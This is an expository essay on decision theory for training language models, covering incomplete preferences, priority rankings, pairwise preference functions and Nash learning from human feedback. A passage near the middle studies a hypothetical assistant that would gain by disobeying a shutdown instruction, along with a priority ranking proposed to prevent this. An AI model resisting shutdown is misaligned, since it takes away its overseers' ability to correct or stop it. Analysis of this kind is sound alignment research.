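*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who can't rank every pair of lotteries. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes Aumann's view that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning that even an ideally rational person might lack a complete ranking.

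Aumann showed that a single utility function can respect incomplete preferences. Whenever a person strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But the function also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, so we can't tell from it which rankings are hers.

A set of utilities keeps that information. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved the relevant theorem in 1998, as did Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it for a finite set of outcomes. It replaces completeness with the trivial requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and slightly strengthens continuity. Preferences satisfy these axioms, along with transitivity and independence, if and only if there is a set U of utilities such that

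p ≿ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

If the utilities in U disagree about two lotteries, the person leaves them unranked. If her preferences are complete, one utility is enough.

The main idea of the proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the change in probabilities from q to p, and that halving or doubling the change makes no difference. Transitivity implies that two improvements add up to an improvement. The improvements, drawn as arrows, therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. A flat plane can separate the cone from any arrow outside it. Each such plane corresponds to a utility that counts every arrow in the cone as an improvement and the outside arrow as a loss, and U is the set of these utilities.

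The zero and unit of each utility in U are arbitrary. Adding a weighted average of two members to U also leaves the order unchanged, because the average ranks one output above another whenever both members do.

The mathematics is harder for infinite sets of outcomes. Aumann (1964), a correction published under the same title, shows that one of the original theorems needs stronger assumptions. McCarthy and colleagues prove that with uncountably many dimensions, preferences can satisfy independence and a standard continuity condition even though no set of utilities represents them. Neither problem arises for responses to a prompt, because there are finitely many of them.

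### Three responses and two utilities

The writer who asked whether his story was ready could get a blunt response, a kind one or a compromise that mentions the stalled plot but plays it down. Suppose a labeller's preferences have two utilities, one that mainly values candour and one that mainly values encouragement:

| Response | Candour | Encouragement | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 3 | 3 |
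| Kind | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Unanimity, which ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher on every utility, doesn't rank any two of these responses. A developer who rules out only dominated options, those worse than some alternative on every utility, therefore keeps all three. Another rule that Benavoli and colleagues discuss keeps the options that are best on at least one utility, which leaves the blunt response and the kind one. Maximising the worst case selects the compromise, because its lower score is higher than the lower score of either other response.

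Unanimity rules out the compromise once the developer chooses between policies. A policy that gives the blunt and kind responses equally often averages 7 for candour and 5.5 for encouragement, which beats the compromise on both utilities. The worst-case rule ranks highest the policy that gives the blunt response 36% of the time and the kind one 64%, which averages about 6.2 on both utilities. It ranks this mix above either response alone, which violates independence.

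The worst-case rule also has a more basic flaw, which is that its choice depends on where each utility's zero is set, and the theorem leaves that arbitrary. We can add 5 to every encouragement score without changing the labeller's preferences. Each response's lower score is then 8 for the blunt response, 4 for the kind one and 6 for the compromise, so the rule selects the blunt response. To use the rule, a developer would need a reason to treat a given level of candour as equal to a given level of encouragement. Unanimity doesn't require such a reason, because it compares options on one utility at a time.

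Under unanimity, a loss on any one utility blocks a preference, however small the loss. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' simulated examples, a person with two utilities compares an option that scores 9.1 and 8.9 with one that scores 9.5 and 3.1, and can't choose between them. A real person might well prefer the first, which would mean that her set contains less extreme utilities. For example, if our labeller always gives candour at least half the weight, every utility in her set ranks the blunt response above the kind one. The scores are 6.5 and 6 at equal weights, and more weight on candour widens the gap.

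The same approach works across prompts. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that without completeness, Anscombe and Aumann's axioms lead to a set of utilities that can vary with the state. If prompts are treated as states, this is a set of rewards that can differ in their exchange rates between prompts. Suppose a new model improves a medical answer by one unit and makes a poem worse by one unit. If the developer thinks a medical unit is worth between 2 and 100 units of poetry, every reward in the set favours the new model, so the developer doesn't need an exact rate.

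To learn a person's set of utilities, a developer has to let her choose more than one response. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utilities who could do this. From 100 choices among 60 options, their method recovered both utilities, but only up to an increasing transformation of each. Learning the size of the gaps in utility between options would still require choices between lotteries.

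### All the rewards that fit the labels

A labeller can have a single utility while her labels fit many. In the example of a children's medicine, set the bad response at 0 and the excellent one at 1. Her ranking then fits any utility m between 0 and 1 for the middling response, which refers the parent to a pharmacist. A developer can treat all these possibilities as a set and compare policies by unanimity:

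| Policy | Bad | Middling | Excellent | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.5 + 0.3m |
| Q | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.4 + 0.5m |
| R | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.6 + 0.3m |

R is better than P and Q for every value of m between 0 and 1, so the labels are enough to choose it. Economists call this stochastic dominance, meaning that for any given response, R is at least as likely as P or Q to produce one at least as good. If R isn't available, the labels don't determine the choice between P and Q, because Q is better when m is above 0.5 and worse when m is below it. A single lottery question would resolve this by asking whether the labeller prefers a guaranteed middling response to an even chance of an excellent or a bad one.

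Danan and colleagues distinguish people who are indecisive from people who have complete preferences that we only partly know. The same mathematics covers both cases, but they should be handled differently. The medicine labeller can say whether Q is better than P, so more data would shrink the set of rewards. It also makes sense to ask how probable each value of m is, since there is a right answer. Asking the short story's labeller more questions may only confirm that she can't rank candour against kindness. If she can't, a developer who averages her two utilities is making their own decision rather than estimating her view.

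A developer can face both problems at once. Benavoli and colleagues' method assumes that a person has several utilities and uses probabilities to express uncertainty about what they are.

Training several reward models on the same labels may not reveal the full range of compatible rewards, because networks can share a tendency to space rewards evenly, as in Kirchner's toy experiment. They might all put m near 0.5 even though the labels allow any value. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement among all compatible rewards.

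The full set of compatible rewards can also be too large to be useful. If the labels only rank the outputs for each prompt, a new model that does worse on even one prompt can't be better under every compatible reward, because under some of these rewards, the loss on that prompt outweighs the gains on all the others. Training that improves most answers tends to worsen a few, so hardly any real training run would count as an improvement by this standard.

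### When one consideration always comes first

The parent who refuses any chance of a lethal dose has a complete ranking but violates continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that lists of numbers can represent any preferences that satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. We compare two lists by their first numbers, and look at the second numbers only if the first are equal. This is called a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words the same way.

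A set of ordinary utilities can't represent a priority ranking. McCarthy and colleagues show that preferences represented by such a set always satisfy a continuity condition, which a priority ranking violates. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) also finds that its method of constructing utilities with several attributes fails for lexicographic preferences.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. They add an axiom called memorylessness, which says that past events don't change a person's preferences about what follows, unless an event ends the process. Together with completeness, transitivity and independence, this holds if and only if utilities have the form

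u(event, then future) = r(event) + Γ(event) · u(future).

Here r and u are lists with one number for each priority. Γ is a matrix that serves as a discount factor. It lets future higher-priority numbers affect lower-priority ones, but not the reverse.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough under an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is catastrophic, and any gamble with even a tiny chance of it is worse than every safe option. Continuity still holds among the safe options. The person then compares policies by their chance of catastrophe, and considers ordinary utility only if those chances are equal. A catastrophe also cancels the value of whatever came before it. If a useful step is worth 10 and the chance of a later catastrophe is 1%, the step contributes 9.9.

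Limiting risk is more familiar than ranking priorities, but it gives different results. Suppose a useful policy has a two-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a dull one has none, and the limit is one in a million. The best policy within the limit chooses randomly between the two, while under a priority ranking, the dull one is best. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a priority ranking never requires random choice, and that a single policy is best from every starting point. The proof assumes that later events count for less than earlier ones at every priority level. Their catastrophe model violates this assumption because it counts a late catastrophe as much as an early one. This shouldn't matter for responses of limited length, because a developer can find the best policy by working backwards from the last token.

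The main objection to priority rankings is that the second number will almost never affect the ranking, because two language models will practically never have exactly the same chance of recommending a lethal dose. A useless model with a risk of 1.000 in a billion would rank above an excellent one with a risk of 1.001 in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that priority rankings suit only objectives that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

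Some algorithms soften the ranking by treating small differences in the first priority as ties, which can create cycles. Suppose three models have risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in a million, the riskier ones are more useful, and differences below 0.5 in a million count as ties. The second model then beats the first on usefulness and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on safety.

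No finite set of labels or lottery questions can prove that a labeller has a priority ranking, so in practice such a ranking expresses a developer's policy. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) shows that a priority ranking can be combined with incomplete preferences, so a developer could put safety first and still leave candour and kindness unranked.

### What to do with undecided choices

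A set of utilities leaves many choices open, but training has to produce some policy. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective and point out that each one ranks all policies, so none of them could express our labeller's inability to choose.

One solution is to keep the current policy unless another is better on every utility. In the story example, a model that always gives the compromise would switch to an even mix of the other two responses. A model that always gives the kind response would never change, because nothing else scores as high on encouragement. A model that always gives the blunt response wouldn't change either. The result therefore depends on the starting policy, so a developer who uses this rule should choose that policy deliberately.

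A chatbot can also ask the writer whether he wants candid criticism or encouragement. Asking is better than a default when users want different things and can say so. It takes the user some time, and it doesn't help if he can't choose either.

### Does safety require incomplete preferences?

Benavoli and colleagues argued in December 2025 that it does. Their assistant learns a person's utility from her choices and can carry out a proposal, drop it, or let her decide.

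Suppose an assistant proposes a new ending for a story. It thinks the change has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to the writer and a 40% chance of being worth −1, while keeping the old ending is worth 0. Making the change has an expected value of 0.2. Asking the writer first is worth 0.6 if she never makes mistakes, because she accepts only good changes. If she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is still worth 0.4. But if the assistant is certain that the change is good, making it is worth 1 and asking is worth only 0.8. An assistant with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

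Forced choices can produce apparent mistakes of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person forced to choose between incomparable options weighs her utilities against each other, with weights that vary between occasions. Suppose our labeller gives candour half the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks the blunt response over the kind one about two thirds of the time. But she always picks a blunt response without a typo over the same response with it, if correcting the typo raises both utilities. An assistant that is certain about her utility then won't defer to her.

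Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the assistant instead allows for several utilities, and the person follows her preferences without error, no other action beats deferring on every utility. But the same might be true of acting without asking, and the theorem doesn't determine which the assistant should choose. In their model, an undecided assistant does nothing, so the default is again important.

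Uncertainty also plays a larger role in the theorems than incompleteness does. An assistant that assumes a single utility can still have good reason to defer if it is unsure what that utility is, as the example of the new ending shows. In 1,000 simulations of assistants that assumed a single utility, one that used only its best estimate never deferred, while those that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. So the paper gives a good reason to let labellers say they can't choose, but it doesn't prove that every safe assistant must represent incomplete preferences.

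Benavoli and colleagues use a priority ranking for a different problem, an assistant that might resist being switched off. If obeying a shutdown instruction earns a bonus of 100 and each further task is worth 1, the assistant gains by disobeying whenever it could complete more than 100 tasks. Enough tasks would outweigh any fixed bonus, so they rank obedience above any number of tasks. They prove that this ranking makes the assistant obey without otherwise changing its preferences between tasks, but they leave open how to build it into a real system.

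They also acknowledge that strict priorities can paralyse an assistant. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot can't drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and its consequences are easier to model. But their model treats obedience as certain once the assistant chooses it. If ordinary actions could slightly change the chance that a later shutdown succeeds, the assistant would choose nearly every action by its effect on that chance, and usefulness would again count only in exact ties.

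## Pairwise preference functions in place of a score

A set of utilities and a priority ranking both require transitive preferences, so neither can describe labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A pairwise preference function can describe them because it doesn't score each response alone. It takes a prompt and two responses and returns P(y, y′), the probability that a labeller prefers the first response to the second. It requires only that P(y, y′) and P(y′, y) add up to 1. The developer still has to choose a policy, but without a score to maximize.

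### Fishburn's utility for pairs

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn worked out a theory of this kind for lotteries in 1982. As Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, present it, a function φ of two lotteries replaces the utility of one:

p is preferred to q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0.

The function is skew-symmetric, meaning φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). It is also bilinear, so its value for two lotteries is the average of its values for pairs of outcomes, with one outcome drawn from each lottery.

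Such a φ exists if and only if preferences satisfy three axioms. Continuity requires that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. Convexity requires, among other things, that someone who prefers both p and q to r also prefers every mixture of p and q to r. The third axiom, symmetry, is more technical, and Fishburn wasn't sure whether it was a testable claim or a convention. If we add transitivity and independence, φ(p, q) becomes u(p) − u(q), the difference between two ordinary expected utilities. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) note that every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a special case of Fishburn's.

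The size of φ matters as well as its sign. Suppose a parent is indifferent between the middling answer about a child's medicine and a gamble with an 80% chance of the excellent answer and a 20% chance of the bad one. Then 0.8 × φ(excellent, middling) = 0.2 × φ(middling, bad), so φ(middling, bad) is four times φ(excellent, middling). With an ordinary utility, φ(excellent, bad) would be the sum of the two. In Fishburn's theory it can be any number, and only further questions about gambles can determine it. If it were negative, the parent would prefer the bad answer to the excellent one, and the three preferences would form a cycle.

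### Maximal lotteries

Preference cycles don't rule out a best choice if lotteries are allowed. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) points out that von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees a lottery that the person likes at least as much as any other.

In voting theory, φ(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn studied them in 1984. If one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always selects it. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates compare three budgets and prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The maximal lottery gives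 A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. Oddly, if A's lead over B grew, the extra probability would go to C, which beats A.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) derives the maximal lottery rule from two requirements. The first is that if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group should accept it too. The second is that adding near copies of an option shouldn't affect the other options' chances. Bradley–Terry rewards fail the second requirement. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time but B gets the highest reward, and adding a copy of C widens B's lead. The maximal lottery always selects A, however many copies of C there are.

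### Training towards an equilibrium

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to language models. They train a network to predict P(y, y′) from a prompt and both responses. One policy's win rate against another is the average of P(y, y′) when y comes from the first policy and y′ from the second. They look for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that the method approximates maximal lotteries.

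Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 2/3. A policy that gives each response a third of the time ties with all of them:

| Rival | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Always C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

It therefore ties with every mixture of them too. Any other policy loses to at least one policy. For example, "always C" wins 54% of the time against a policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

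Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. At that equilibrium,

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y, π)/β),

where P(y, π) is the win rate of response y against the policy itself. This is the formula for ordinary reward training, except that the reward now depends on the policy. In the cycle, Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal, so reward training leaves a reference policy of 50%, 25% and 25% unchanged. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 42%, 23% and 35%.

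Their algorithm, Nash-MD, works without storing old policies. At each step it blends the current policy with the reference policy, estimates how often each response beats this blend, and raises the probability of the responses that win most. They prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of one over the number of steps in the idealised case where the win rates are known exactly and every probability can be set separately.

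In a summarisation experiment judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained by RLHF 60% of the time. A version trained only against the starting policy beat the RLHF policy 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is superior, since the two used different learned models and the settings were not carefully tuned.

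Supporters also argue that equilibrium training keeps responses diverse. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with cyclic preferences over three colours. A model trained this way named each colour about a third of the time, while reward training settled on one arbitrary colour. They acknowledge that a KL penalty reduces this loss of diversity by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

Diversity is not guaranteed, however. In their paper on Condorcet cycles, Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied and the penalty is negligible, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise, it mixes at least three responses. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth is preferred to them by majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The policy always gives the fourth, so the large minorities who preferred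 another response never get it.

### A score plus a cycle

A network that reads both responses together has to run once for each pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by computing a short list of numbers for each response and comparing the lists with simple arithmetic. In the smallest version, each response gets two numbers, a and b, and the log odds that it beats another response with numbers a′ and b′ are

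a · b′ − b · a′.

"Beyond Bradley-Terry Models: A General Preference Model for Language Model Alignment" represents each response as a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case the list is a pair, and the probability that response (a, b) beats response (a′, b′) is the logistic function of ab′ − a′b. If b is 1 for every response, this expression becomes a − a′, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score. Pairs can also represent cycles, which a single score cannot. For example, if three responses lie evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.9, each beats the next about two thirds of the time. Longer lists can reproduce any pattern of win rates among a finite set of responses. In tests on artificial cycles, the method was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

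*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds an ordinary score to this cyclic term, so that the log odds are r(y) − r(y′) plus the cyclic term. The paper argues that lists of a fixed length can't always represent a complicated cycle together with a response that beats everything in it, whereas a score can be as high as necessary. On artificial data of that kind, the combined model learned faster and ended up more accurate than the cyclic term alone.

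On RewardBench 2, the benchmark that mainly tests whether a model prefers right answers, the gains were small. The table gives the better of two list lengths where there was a choice:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cyclic term only | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Score plus cyclic term | 57.6 | 71.0 |

Right answers should beat wrong ones without any cycles, so it isn't clear that the cyclic term improved the results by representing cycles. In one of the Llama versions, removing a constraint that the theory calls for raised the result by 0.6 points, so differences of this size may mean little. In the Gemma model, the cyclic term also contained some of the score. The theory requires the lists to average zero, but they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and comparing each response with that average gives a ranking.

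Policies trained with the combined model did better in conversation tests. On Arena-Hard, the best Gemma-based policy won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% with Bradley–Terry and 42.1% with the cyclic term alone. However, that run also used a new training schedule, which gave the score extra weight at first and gradually introduced the cyclic term, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the preference model.

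### Several hidden rankings

Another way to represent cycles is to keep scores but use several sets of them, as Chawla and colleagues do with their pool of judges. For each answer, their statistical model draws one hidden ranking at random, then either tosses a coin or chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that ranking's scores. With weights w for the rankings and coin-toss probabilities α, the chance of choosing y over y′ is

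Σₖ wₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θₖ(y) − θₖ(y′))],

where θₖ(y) is the score of y in ranking k.

A mixture of rankings is less flexible than a pairwise preference function. Any one ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three win rates in a mixture can't add up to more than 2. A mixture can produce a cycle in which each win rate is 2/3, but not one in which each is 90%.

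Accepting this restriction gives a more informative description. When Chawla and colleagues fitted human answers about whom a runaway car should hit, they found one ranking with a weight of 59% that protected children and pregnant women, and another with a weight of 26% that protected doctors and executives. A developer who knew this could offer users a choice between policies instead of training a single policy on the pooled win rates.

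For language models, using several rankings improved predictions of held-out choices most on the moral dilemmas and on questions about the half-lives of isotopes. The number of rankings is uncertain because several estimates for real models were close to five. That was the most the method allowed, and in tests on artificial data it worked well with up to four rankings but worse with five.

Some hidden rankings look like factual confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among 50 American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Different mixtures of rankings can also produce the same pairwise frequencies. If half of all answers follow the ranking A, B, C and half follow C, B, A, every win rate is 50%. The same is true if half follow B, A, C and half follow C, A, B.

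### Does a preference function assume less?

A pairwise preference function assumes less than a score does about choices between two responses. It doesn't require preferences to be transitive or choice probabilities to follow the Bradley–Terry model. But training has to compare policies, each of which is a lottery over responses. Comparing policies by average win rate assumes that preferences between lotteries can be found by averaging preferences between individual responses.

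Suppose a parent asks about a child's medicine. One policy gives an excellent answer 51% of the time and a lethal dose 49% of the time, while another always refers the parent to a pharmacist. The first policy wins 51% of comparisons, so a rule that ranks policies by average win rate prefers it, though few parents would. The rule counts a loss to the referral the same whether the losing answer was clumsy or deadly. A policy that always gave the excellent answer would beat both, but a KL limit can put it out of reach.

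Averaging can even create cycles where the labeller has none. Suppose she ranks five responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without hesitation, and a developer compares three policies:

- X gives response 4 with probability 60% and response 1 with probability 40%.
- Y always gives response 3.
- Z gives response 5 with probability 40% and response 2 with probability 60%.

Pairwise preferences can form a cycle in which X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time and Z beats X 64% of the time. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Ranking X, Y and Z by average utility would never produce such a cycle.

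The problem of scale also returns. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives C 71% of the time if φ is the margin in win rates, 85% if φ is the log odds, and a third of the time if φ records only which response the majority prefers. All three versions agree on which response is preferred in each pair, and the labels don't determine which version to use. Lottery questions could, but φ has many more values to find than a utility function does. For nine responses, there are seven free utilities once we fix the zero and the unit, while Fishburn's φ has 35 free values.

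Brandl and Brandt offer the best defence of counting every win equally. They show that if voters may rank the options in any order, a method that treats voters alike, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options has to compare lotteries by which one is more likely to produce the preferred option. This is a good reason to count wins when only rankings are available, but it doesn't show that the parent would accept the gamble.

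### What is gained, and at what price

The strongest result in favour of equilibrium training concerns people who disagree, and assumes that each person has an ordinary utility function. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) suppose that users value responses between 0 and 1 and choose between two responses with log odds equal to k times the difference in value. When k is 5, the best policy within a KL limit has at most about 2.5 times the average utility of the policy Nash learning finds. For RLHF, the corresponding factor can grow exponentially with k, because a reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best and the KL limit may force a choice between two responses that labellers rarely compared.

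Gölz and colleagues also prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a better factor than Nash learning's. Their proof uses a small minority with much stronger preferences than everyone else. With k = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every win rate is then 50%, although A has 2.5 times the average value of any other response. The equilibrium can't favour A because the preference function doesn't reflect this difference.

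Pairwise preference functions have substantial drawbacks. Ranking 20 responses takes 20 runs of a reward model but 190 runs of a network that reads pairs, or 380 if the developer tries both orders. Trying both orders is often necessary because the network's output can change when the responses swap places. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which computes a short list of numbers for each response, needs only 20 runs. Equilibrium training also needs a second response to compare with each one the policy generates. A pairwise function also has more to learn from the same labels.

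Cycles alone don't seem to justify this extra work. The best evidence from people is still Xing's analysis of the Chatbot Arena votes, where the cyclic part was small. After the correction for noise, using scores lost about as much information per comparison as mistaking a 50% win rate for 52%. The cyclic part was larger than noise would produce whether Xing required 50, 100 or 200 votes per pair. But those votes were used to compare whole chatbots, and nobody has measured the cyclic part in people's repeated choices between responses to the same prompt, where it could be larger.

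A better reason to use a pairwise function is that Bradley–Terry rewards can fail to put the right response first even when preferences contain no cycle, as in Xing's three-response example. But if the majority preferences form a ranking, a score that follows it also puts the right response first, and it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. Equilibrium training makes most sense for prompts where people's disagreements form lasting cycles, such as questions of taste or politics. To find those prompts, developers would need many people to compare the same few responses.
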